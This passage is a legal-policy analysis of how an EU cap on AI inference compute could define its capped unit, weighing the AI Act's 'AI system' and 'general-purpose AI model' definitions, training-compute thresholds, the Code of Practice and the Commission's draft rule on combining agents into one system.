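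A drafter could try to avoid this by counting at only one level. If only the innermost systems count, an outer system can direct ten inner ones at 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and use nine times the cap in total without any inner system exceeding it. If only the outermost system counts, the law has to define where that system ends. Article 3(1) sets no maximum size, and a cloud platform that hosts thousands of customers' products might itself meet the definition. Counting at every level has nearly the same effect as counting at the outermost, because the largest system's total includes all the others. Counting larger systems makes it harder to hide coordination, but it also combines the compute of more unrelated users.

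### A new interface, a new allowance

The opposite problem is fragmentation. The EU AI Act calls anyone who integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider", whether the model is their own or someone else's (Article 3(68)). Adding a user interface can turn a model into a system (Recital 97), so every developer who adds one to the same weights can have a new AI system. Under a per-system cap, each of these systems would get its own allowance.

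In many cases this is the right result. If 1,000 unrelated developers each build an application on the model and run it at 10^16 FLOP/s, their combined use is 10^19 FLOP/s, but no single task receives that much computation. However, under the definition, one developer who splits a single job across 1,000 applications would also get 1,000 allowances. Using Aguirre's conversion, 10^16 FLOP/s takes about ten H100 chips. A web page with a text box costs far less than those chips, so creating the extra "systems" would add little to the total cost.

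AI agents make the extra text boxes unnecessary. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. On that view, 1,000 agents working on one piece of software could count as 1,000 systems at 10^13 FLOP/s each, unless another rule treats them as one.

The Digital Omnibus brings some related systems under one supervisor. Its new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Union extended this to systems whose provider and model developer belong to the same undertaking, roughly the same business group. Exceptions include certain systems from financial institutions. An inspector at the AI Office could therefore see a company's chatbot,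 coding assistant and other variants together, which would make deliberate splitting easier to notice. But the variants remain legally separate systems, and the arrangement does not cover independent developers who build on the same weights.

### Whether a sharper boundary would help

Sun and colleagues' *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* is the most thorough attempt so far to improve these definitions. They searched three databases for academic papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. Of the 896 papers they screened, only 37 met their criteria. They searched government documents, standards and policy papers by hand, including Chinese documents that a native speaker translated. The sample still leans towards English-language and European sources, and they could read some of the paywalled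 technical standards only in previews or summaries.

They found that most official definitions descend from a 2019 OECD report, which drew on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, an agent consists of a program and an architecture, and the architecture includes sensors, actuators (the parts that act on the world) and a computing device. The OECD report listed sensors, actuators and an "operational logic", but left out the computing device, which is the part a compute cap needs. It also allowed the sensors and actuators to be people, so a credit-scoring program might form a system only together with the bank employee who approves the loan. An inspector cannot measure FLOP/s for a system defined as a logic and people, without the machine that runs the logic. The Commission's guidelines interpret "machine-based" to include hardware,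 but they are not binding.

The boundary that Sun and colleagues propose, between trained weights with their architecture and the system's other components, is fairly easy to apply to scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with instructions, stores its notes and lets it use tools:

- Memory stores, planning modules and mechanisms for using tools are system components.
- A filter that checks inputs or outputs is a system component, and may also count as a model if developers trained it.
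- The "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is, is a setting and not a component.
- System prompts, such as the chatbot's standing instructions, are outside the model, but their place in the system is less clear. The discussion accepts that a stored prompt can be a core component of the system, while the summary tables class it as an input.
- Whether the tools available to an agent belong to its system is a question the paper leaves open.

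For a cap, the list would help an inspector decide which programs to include once the system's outer boundary is known. Suppose the chatbot has a trained filter with one billion weights that reads every token. The filter adds about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s across the service, which is 1% of the total. Treating the whole service as the system, rather than a single session, changes the total by a factor of 20,000. A cap therefore depends much more on the line between one system and the next than on the line between a model and the system around it, which Sun and colleagues have clarified.

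Whether tools count as part of the system is unresolved, and it could matter much more than the filter. An agent might call a calculator, which adds almost no computation, or another company's model that is larger than its own. If tools don't count, a developer can move most of the computation into them and leave a small, slow model in charge. But counting every available tool might make a search engine used by billions of people part of the system.

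Sun and colleagues come closer to a counting rule when they treat several trained parts as one model if the parts produce a single inference together and cannot do so alone. This keeps a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, from counting as dozens of models. A drafter could adapt the test to systems by asking which parts jointly produce a result, but would have to drop the condition that the parts cannot work alone. Coordinated agents usually can work alone, so under that condition the test would separate copies that a cap needs to add together.

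The paper also endorses a proposal that providers state in their documentation where they consider their model to end. That is sensible for ensuring that somebody is responsible for each component. If extended to systems, it would be a poor rule for a cap, because the company subject to the cap would choose the unit of measurement.

### The case for keeping the term

The best argument for using "AI system" anyway is that many governments already share the definition. The OECD's members agreed on it after years of discussion, and the EU, the international standards bodies and the US standards agency have all drawn on the OECD's work. A cap would need international agreement more than most AI rules do, because a company can move inference to another country by sending requests to a different data centre. The disagreement over chess programs shows that people can interpret the same definition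 differently, but negotiators would at least start from a common text.

The term also covers the software through which models act. A cap that counted only the model's own operations would miss searches, simulations and other programs that contribute to the same work. Sun and colleagues describe a criminal case that illustrates how much the software around a model can matter. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such material. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. For a cap on speed, the equivalent would be scaffolding that turns a model answering one question at a time into one that works continuously.

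These are good reasons to use "AI system" to decide which machines a cap covers, with a separate rule for which computations to add together. Sun and colleagues recommend coining a term when no existing one fits what a regulation is meant to control, and "capped unit" could be such a term. The OECD definition allows for this, since the OECD advises that "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor the definition" in a specific context.

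## Using the "general-purpose AI model" as the capped unit

The general-purpose AI model looks like a better unit for a cap than the AI system, because EU law already sets a compute threshold for it. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Providers already have to estimate training compute, so a drafter might hope to add a limit on inference compute, in FLOP/s, for the same unit. In the running example, the model with 100 billion weights would have one limit, covering the chatbot and the recruitment tool together.

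### What the 10^25 figure does

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because assessing capabilities takes time and invites argument, paragraph 2 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

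The figure measures the total compute used in training, not a rate, so serving more users does not bring a finished model closer to it. Providers may exceed the figure, but they must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If they meet these duties, they may run the model at any speed.

The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider has to produce the evidence, and cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. This procedure works for a classification that lasts months or years,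 but it would work badly for a speed limit, because every reading over the limit could become a dispute about how capable the model is.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which don't need a full new law. It could perhaps use this power to treat heavy inference as a sign of high-impact capabilities, but it could hardly use the power to impose a cap, since Article 51 only classifies models.

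### Why the Act counts training

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10^25 figure was meant to identify the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a detailed case for using training compute to do this. Researchers had found that models became more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, so a regulator can act before anyone uses the model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small developers.

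Erben and colleagues call the figure the best available proxy before deployment and recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They do not claim that it measures danger.

These advantages only partly carry over to inference. A company plans a training run in advance but cannot know how many people will use its chatbot, so it would have to measure its rate of inference compute continuously. Cost would also keep fewer companies below the cap. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas about ten H100s can run at the hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s.

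### Which computation counts

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes cumulative training compute as covering activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They then list specific cases. The last row of the table, on ordinary use, is an addition to that list.

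| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | no |
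| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | no |
| Training a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one | no |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during training | no |
| Answering users after deployment | no, unless the answers become private training data |

Inference therefore counts in one case, the generation of synthetic data, where a developer runs a model and keeps some of its output. Suppose the developer trained the example model on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as inference, so the total is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The developer then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, keeps the best tenth and trains the model on that. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra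 training 6 × 10^23, which brings the total to about 1.16 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the guidelines counted only the extra training, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, still below it.

Serving the public doesn't have this effect. At 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the chatbot performs 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 17 months, as much as the original training, but adds nothing to the model's total. If the company later trained on the chatbot's private answers, the rule on synthetic data would arguably count the computation used to generate them. The test under the guidelines is whether the outputs feed back into the weights, regardless of how fast the model produced them.

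The Commission's rule on distillation also differs from Aguirre's, which would add the larger model's training compute to the total for the small model that learned from it. The Commission adds only the compute used to generate any private data. Under the Commission's rule, a small distilled model can therefore stay well below 10^25 FLOP. It also needs fewer operations per token, so it produces more text at any given FLOP/s.

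The Commission's methods for estimating training compute are easier to reuse than its list of what counts. One method multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran L, their peak speed H and the share of that speed they actually achieved U:

C = N × L × H × U.

Dividing by L gives a rate, N × H × U. If 400 H100s serve the chatbot at half their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, they run at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in total, which matches the estimate from tokens. The other method uses the model's architecture. For typical large language models, it reduces to six operations per weight per training token. For inference, the drafter would replace six with two and count tokens per second.

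Two details need changing before either method could support a cap. First, the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a company that reported exactly 10^16 FLOP/s might be running at 1.3 × 10^16. A drafter can allow for that by setting the limit lower or by requiring better measurements near it. Second, the guidelines count all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, but companies can also run models using whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't involve floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues, advised the EU to write "operations" instead. The advice matters more for a cap on inference, because converting a trained model's weights to small whole numbers is a common way to make it cheaper to run.

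### Where one model ends and the next begins

A cap per model needs a test for when two models count as the same model. The guidelines come closer to providing this test than the Act's rules on AI systems do.

Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. This much compute is typical for training a model with about a billion weights on a large amount of data. A model can meet the criterion but be too narrow to count as general-purpose, or miss it but be general enough to count. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess, forecast weather or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, so a cap on general-purpose models would let anyone run it at any speed.

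The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. It chose this reading because developers compress, merge and retrain models so continuously that any finer boundary would be hard to draw. Under a cap, a provider could not obtain a second allowance by fine-tuning the model for lawyers or releasing it under a new version number.

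Someone other than the original provider who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the recruitment company would use to teach the model to read job applications.

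A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the example model, the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 90 times lower than a third of the model's actual training compute, so the recruitment company has good reason to ask for the true figure. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test in 2025 but thought the number might grow.

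The one-third test determines who has duties, but a cap would also need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one. Suppose the recruitment company fine-tunes lightly and runs the result on its own chips. It is not a provider of a general-purpose model, but its weights differ from the original ones. If they still count as the original model, the company's use draws on an allowance shared with a chatbot run by someone else. If they count as a new model, the company gets a full allowance of its own after an afternoon of fine-tuning. The guidelines don't settle this because their purpose didn't require adding up inference compute.

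*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a separate study commissioned by the Joint Research Centre, proposes either measuring how far a modified model's capabilities or individual answers differ from the original's, or using proxies such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning. Comparing behaviour makes sense for deciding whether old safety tests still apply. It would be a perverse rule for a cap, because a developer could get another compute allowance by making the model answer differently.

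### Running scale in Annex XIII and the Code of Practice

None of these rules caps inference, but several take account of how widely or intensively people run a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model as posing systemic risk. The list on the *Annex XIII* page of Prighter, a compliance firm, begins with the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute. It allows estimates of the cost, time or energy of training in place of a count of operations. Recital 111 also mentions criteria that concern a model in use: its autonomy and scalability, the tools it can access and the number of its users.

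Only the number of users has a numerical threshold. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that the annex presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Their study, also for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and suggests that large providers report monthly user counts. The main danger they associate with reach is bias, because a slight political or cultural slant can affect public opinion when millions of people encounter it every day. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

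Reach is close to the opposite of what an inference cap should measure. If 20,000 people each have one conversation with the chatbot, its reach grows by 20,000, though no single task receives much computation. One person who directs 1,000 agents adds only one to reach, however much computation those agents use.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to the concern behind a cap. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups responsible for its safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", but its recitals say that a risk assessment should include the "computing resources available at inference time", along with the software around the model.

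Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk other than the model's own capabilities and tendencies. The first is access to tools, physical systems or computational power, with "allowing a model to increase its speed of operations" as the example for computational power. The second is scalability, with rapid inference and parallelisation among the examples. Later items include the number of users and interactions with other AI models or systems. Almost the same concerns lead people to propose an inference cap, but the appendix gives no figure for any of them. A provider has to consider speed when identifying risks, but may judge the speed acceptable.

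Elsewhere the same chapter attaches some consequences to inference:

- Providers choose trigger points for light evaluations of a model, and may define them by inference compute as well as by training compute or time.
- When they test a model, they should adapt the compute it can use at inference, so that a mean allowance doesn't hide what it can do.
- If more inference compute materially changes what a model can do, and so undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the provider has to update its report to the AI Office. For a deliberate change, it must finish the update before putting the change on the market.

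The last of these is the closest thing in the EU framework to a limit on running speed, but it depends on the provider's own judgment of what is material and covers only signatories whose models pose systemic risk. It also concerns how much compute the model has available, which may mean longer thinking per question rather than a higher rate of compute. Its main use to a drafter is as evidence that providers can already be expected to know how their models' abilities change with inference compute. A cap could require them to report the same measurements in FLOP/s.

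### The weakening link between training and capability

Training compute was a better guide to capability when the Act's negotiators settled on it than it is now. One difficulty, which Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the threshold is fixed while the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows sixteenfold in two years. The safety chapter's drafters said in a statement on an EU AI Act documents page that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop matching that group. The Commission can fix this by raising the threshold.

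Raising the threshold does not address the more basic objection that one number cannot describe a model. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the threshold for departing from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. Erben and colleagues defend thresholds but agree that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. They cite OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, as well as synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from games or exercises against itself. Much of the computation in self-play is effectively inference.

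Ansari draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. The last, which is the effect Ord describes, needs no further training.

One response is to combine the two quantities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of logarithms:

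a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

The weights a and b would have to come from experiments. Ord estimates that 10,000 times as much inference might replace 1,000 times as much training. Four factors of ten in inference would then match three in training, so b would be roughly three quarters of a. The paper calls its measure imperfect. One flaw is that a logarithm rises without limit, whereas Ord points out that many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also warns that including deployment in the threshold "would face serious problems".

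The strongest evidence against training thresholds is therefore a reason to pay attention to inference, but it does not support a cap on a model's total inference, because an answer improves only with the inference spent on that answer. A model that handles a million tax questions at once answers each of them no better than if it handled only one. If a drafter put the chatbot's total of 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s into the formula, the score would rise whenever the chatbot gained customers.

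The same evidence is a reason not to cap only models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a compromise drafters may find appealing. The example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be exempt, although heavy inference might raise it to the level of capped models. The 10^23 criterion would be a safer way to decide which models a cap covers.

### One allowance for everyone who uses the weights

An inspector can count a model's computation if the weights stay on the provider's own machines, because the provider can add up the computation used by every request. When anyone can download the weights, copies run on laptops, company servers and rented chips in many countries, and nobody has the total, although the Act treats every copy as the same model.

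This unit at least gives regulators a clear party to hold responsible on paper, the model's provider. The Commission can demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order a recall and, since 2 August 2026, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider that has released its weights cannot see or limit how fast other people run their copies, so fining it for the copies' combined speed would punish it for something outside its control.

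| How people get the model | Can an inspector count it? | Is there an answerable party? | Does it survive splitting? | Does it keep unrelated users apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through its provider | yes | yes | partly, unless the work uses several models | no |
| By downloading the weights | no | not one able to slow every copy | partly, for the same reason | no |

A cap on each model is harder to evade by splitting than a cap on each AI system. A developer can spread its work over 25 data centres, 1,000 applications or any number of accounts, and all of it still counts towards the same model. Adding a text box creates a new system but not a new model, which would require another large pre-training run. Repeating the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the example model would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 208 days at half their peak speed.

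A small model takes much less compute to train. At 10^23 FLOP, the bottom of the general-purpose range, 100 H100s could finish the training in about 23 days. The developer might then use its large model for the hard parts of a job and several small models for the rest, each with its own allowance. A company that trains many models for ordinary commercial reasons would also gain allowances, while a company that trained only one model would have a single allowance for all its customers.

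A cap on the model handles unrelated users worse than a cap on the "AI system", however that term is read. Counting the whole chatbot service as one system already combines 20,000 strangers, and counting the model adds the recruitment tool's customers and everyone else who builds on the weights. The 1,000 unrelated developers in the earlier example, each running an application at 10^16 FLOP/s, would together use 10^19 FLOP/s, which is Miotti and colleagues' proposed limit and a tenth of Aguirre's. Under the hypothetical cap, everyone in the world who uses the model would share the limit of 1,000 simultaneous conversations. Someone would have to decide which users get those conversations, and nobody could enforce that decision on people running downloaded weights.

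Raising the limit to 10^20 FLOP/s so that a popular model can serve ten million ordinary conversations would also let one customer use all 10^20 FLOP/s for a single project.

The model also fails as a unit when one job uses several models. Suppose a coordinating agent runs on one company's model and passes work to agents on the models of four other companies, with each model running at 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the job. Together they use 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, four times the hypothetical cap, but each model stays below the cap if it is doing no other work. Each provider sees only its own fifth of the computation. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* have to document, as far as they know, how software components feed into one another in the systems that use their models. This documentation might reveal the arrangement to the AI Office, but the five models would still count as five units, because the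 agents share a job rather than a model.

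## Deciding when coordinated agents are one system

Agents working on one job can run on several companies' models and through many separate applications, so they can't be reliably grouped by model or product. An inference cap needs a rule for when to add their computation together. EU law has no such rule, and the nearest thing to a precedent is one the European Commission drafted in May 2026 for a different purpose.

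### Coverage and counting

The European Commission runs a help service for companies that have to comply with the AI Act. One of its answers, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the law does not define it. At a minimum, according to the answer, an agent receives input from its environment, processes it, and takes actions that may affect the environment, such as calling a function in another program. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Commission considers the definitions of an AI system in Article 3(1) and a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) "sufficient to cover AI agents".

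A provider can work out which of the Act's rules apply to an agent without knowing how many systems it has. If the agent talks to people or generates content, the transparency rules apply. If it falls into the high-risk class, it will have to meet further requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The autonomy and tool use of the model inside the agent can also help justify classifying that model as a systemic risk.

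Applying a cap requires that number. If the agents in the earlier software example count as 1,000 systems, each is at a thousandth of the hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s. If they count as one system, they are exactly at the cap, and adding another agent would exceed it. The Commission comes closest to addressing this case when it notes that some people use "agentic AI" for "more sophisticated configurations that integrate multiple AI agents". It does not say whether such a configuration is itself a system, and it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

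### The complex-system rule

The Commission's draft rule on combined systems concerns the Act's high-risk class. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, with specific uses in each. A system intended for one of those uses is high-risk unless it passes what the Commission calls the filter, an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do only minor work. To pass, a system must be intended for at least one of these:

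- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a finished human activity;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never passes.

The filter gives companies a reason to divide their products. Suppose the recruitment company rebuilds its tool as four agents: one converts applications into a standard table, one removes duplicates, one scores the applicants and one writes a recommendation. The Act lists converting data and finding duplicates as examples of narrow procedural tasks, so the first two agents might be exempt. A more determined company could also split up the scoring. One agent would extract years of experience, another would check qualifications against a list and a third would sort applications into folders. Each agent would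 then look clerical, even though together they would produce the shortlist.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as "a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification" when they "form part of a more complex AI system" and either their combined intended purpose or their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. To prevent circumvention, "split architectures are assessed as a whole", so parts that would be exempt on their own lose that exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision. The same principle applies to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the linked actions or components together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

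Under the exception in paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still pass the filter if it is "genuinely separable" and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". A component falls outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable, was put into service independently, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. In the recruitment example, the agent that converts applications would stay in the high-risk class because it feeds the scoring. A calendar agent that the employer already used for all its meetings could fall outside the class, even if it now also books interview rooms.

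Paragraph 90 then restates the rule more broadly. Even if a system meets one of the filter's conditions, it cannot use the filter if it belongs to a complex system that influences a high-risk decision, or to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the quoted wording removes the exemption from every part of an agentic system, including the separable functions that paragraph 76 protects. The Commission probably did not intend this. The paragraph's cross-reference to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, should apparently be to paragraph 75.

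Paragraph 75 is most useful for a cap because it assumes that an AI system can be made up of parts that are themselves AI systems. On that view, 1,000 agents can be both 1,000 systems and one system, and the purpose of the rule determines which count matters. A court could not apply the paragraph directly to a cap because it covers only high-risk classification. A drafter could still cite it as evidence that combining separate systems is, or soon will be, a normal technique in EU law.

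### The status of the draft

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, in three parts covering general principles, AI in regulated products, and Annex III. The draft came after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's help-service page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In September BSA, the software industry's trade group, was still asking for changes to the final text in its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

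Like the Commission's earlier guidelines, the final text will not be binding. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide whether a real group of agents is one system. A compute cap could use the same wording, but nobody knows how well it works.

### Shared purpose and shared computation

Under paragraph 76, a component can be left out only if it is separable and does not feed the result. Unlike the test that Sun and colleagues use for the parts of a model, this rule can therefore join agents that could work alone, if their output goes into the decision. A cap also needs to count such agents as part of one system.

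However, the rule joins agents only if they serve a high-risk purpose, and the list of such purposes has little to do with computation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common kinds of agents to the laws they trigger. Recruitment agents are high-risk. Agents that write and deploy code mainly trigger the AI Act's transparency rules and EU cybersecurity law for digital products, while research agents trigger rules including those on transparency and copyright. A team of 10,000 agents searching for a mathematical proof or designing a new AI model could run at 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times the hypothetical cap, without serving any purpose in Annex III. Yet AI that speeds up AI research is one of the main things Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent.

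The Annex III categories also treat some tasks differently even though agents could compute just as fast for both. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not high-risk, as long as it is not intended to evaluate people's personal finances. A similar system that scores individuals would be high-risk.

Another difficulty is that the provider sets the purpose, in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and has to assess it before the system goes on the market. A customer who writes a short script that links 1,000 chatbot sessions has created a coordinated group that no provider intended or described.

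Under its general principles, the European Commission would treat a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable, unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. A general agent platform could therefore be high-risk because its terms of service don't rule out recruitment, even if all its agents are proving theorems. If a cap copied this rule, whether those agents counted as one system might depend on how the provider advertised the platform.

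The phrase "joint outputs" is more promising. An inspector could use it to trace a result back to the systems that contributed to it, much as with a compute causal graph. It also avoids grouping unrelated users' work, since a tax answer for one user and a poem for another are not joint outputs and do not influence the same decision. The following cases compare the draft's grouping with the grouping a cap would need.

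| Arrangement | Does the complex-system rule join the agents? | Should a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Four recruitment agents that pass results along a chain | yes | yes |
| 10,000 agents working on one proof | no, because mathematics is not an Annex III use | yes |
| Two vendors' agents that score the same applicant separately, with an employer comparing the scores | probably, because both scores influence one decision | probably not, because neither computation feeds the other |
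| 1,000 sessions that a customer links with a script to write software | no | yes |
| 20,000 unrelated chatbot sessions | no, though they may all belong to one product | no |

Even "joint outputs" would need rewording. Suppose 1,000 agents each try a different proof and a checking program keeps the one that works. The 999 failures contribute nothing to the text of the proof, so a company could argue that they did not materially influence it. But the search was fast because all 1,000 ran at once. Aguirre's test would probably count the failures, because any of them could have changed the output by succeeding first. A cap that left them out would not limit how fast anyone could search by trial and error.

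Precision also matters far more for a cap than for classification, which has only two outcomes. Once the scoring agent makes the recruitment tool high-risk, the tool's overall class is the same with or without the agent that converts applications. Now suppose a large version of the tool uses 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for scoring, 2 × 10^15 for writing recommendations and 3 × 10^15 for converting applications. The total is 1.1 × 10^16, just over the hypothetical cap. Without the conversion it is 8 × 10^15, which is under the cap. The company could then run its product at that speed only if the conversion agent counted as "genuinely separable", and the draft gives no measure of separability.

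### People between the agents

The draft and Aguirre's proposal lead to opposite answers when a person stands between two groups of agents. The European Commission reasons in paragraph 70 of the draft that adding a person does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether a listed use makes the system high-risk. Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of the person's involvement can matter for the filter, but only as evidence that the system's own tasks are minor, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to take part. But in Aguirre's accounting, a person who significantly changes the input ends the tracing.

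The Commission and Aguirre are concerned with different dangers. A biased ranking that puts an applicant at the bottom of the list harms them whether or not a clerk signs the rejection, so the Commission has good reason to ignore the signature. Aguirre is concerned with AI that runs for a long time, or very quickly, without people understanding and directing it. Real human direction reduces that danger, so it makes sense for the count to take it into account.

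A company could try to stay under the cap by having people carry information between agents. Suppose it divides 2,000 agents into 20 teams, with each team running at 10^15 FLOP/s, and forbids any direct connection between teams. Twenty employees read the teams' results, rewrite a few sentences and pass them on. If every rewrite counts as a significant change, the company has 20 units, each at a tenth of the cap. It has one unit at twice the cap if the employees' involvement doesn't affect how units are counted.

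For a limit on speed, the draft's approach is the safer starting point, because hiring 20 couriers costs little compared with the chips. But ignoring people altogether would go too far, because it would make one unit of two laboratories whose scientists read each other's papers and then give their own AI agents new instructions. Their link is slow and passes through human judgment, whereas the company controls how fast its couriers work.

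The draft contains a standard that could help separate these cases, although the Commission wrote it for AI systems that check past decisions for inconsistencies. Such a system may lead to changes in a human assessment only after "proper" human review, which the Commission says must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and must consider the elements of the original assessment as well as the system's result. A scientist who plans a new experiment after reading a paper might meet that standard, but someone who rewrites a few sentences would not. An inspector would still need evidence of what the person did, but "meaningful and comprehensive" gives a court more guidance than "significant change".

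### Industry objections and the danger of splitting

BSA is the rule's main critic, and its most important complaint concerns companies that make components. A company may develop a harmless system, such as one that removes duplicate records, and sell it to a customer who builds it into a recruitment tool. BSA argues that the draft would subject the original developer to high-risk duties because of the customer's later decision. It says that Article 25 of the Act already places this responsibility on the company that changes the system's use, and that non-binding guidelines should not reassign it.

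Paragraph 90 supports this reading better than paragraph 75 does. Paragraph 75 classifies the combination, which does not necessarily affect each supplier's duties. Under paragraph 90, the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk", and high-risk duties fall mainly on the provider of whatever has that classification. The European Commission may not have meant to change who is responsible, since it repeats the Article 25 rule elsewhere in the draft and promises separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. In that case, paragraph 90 needs rewriting.

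BSA also objects to the vocabulary. It calls the tests of whether components are "genuinely separable" or "contribute to a high-risk purpose" unworkable, and says "material influence" has no dependable limit, so it might cover a company's whole platform or way of working. This criticism is fair, since a personnel department's email system carries every application and every decision, and a determined inspector could argue that it influences the result.

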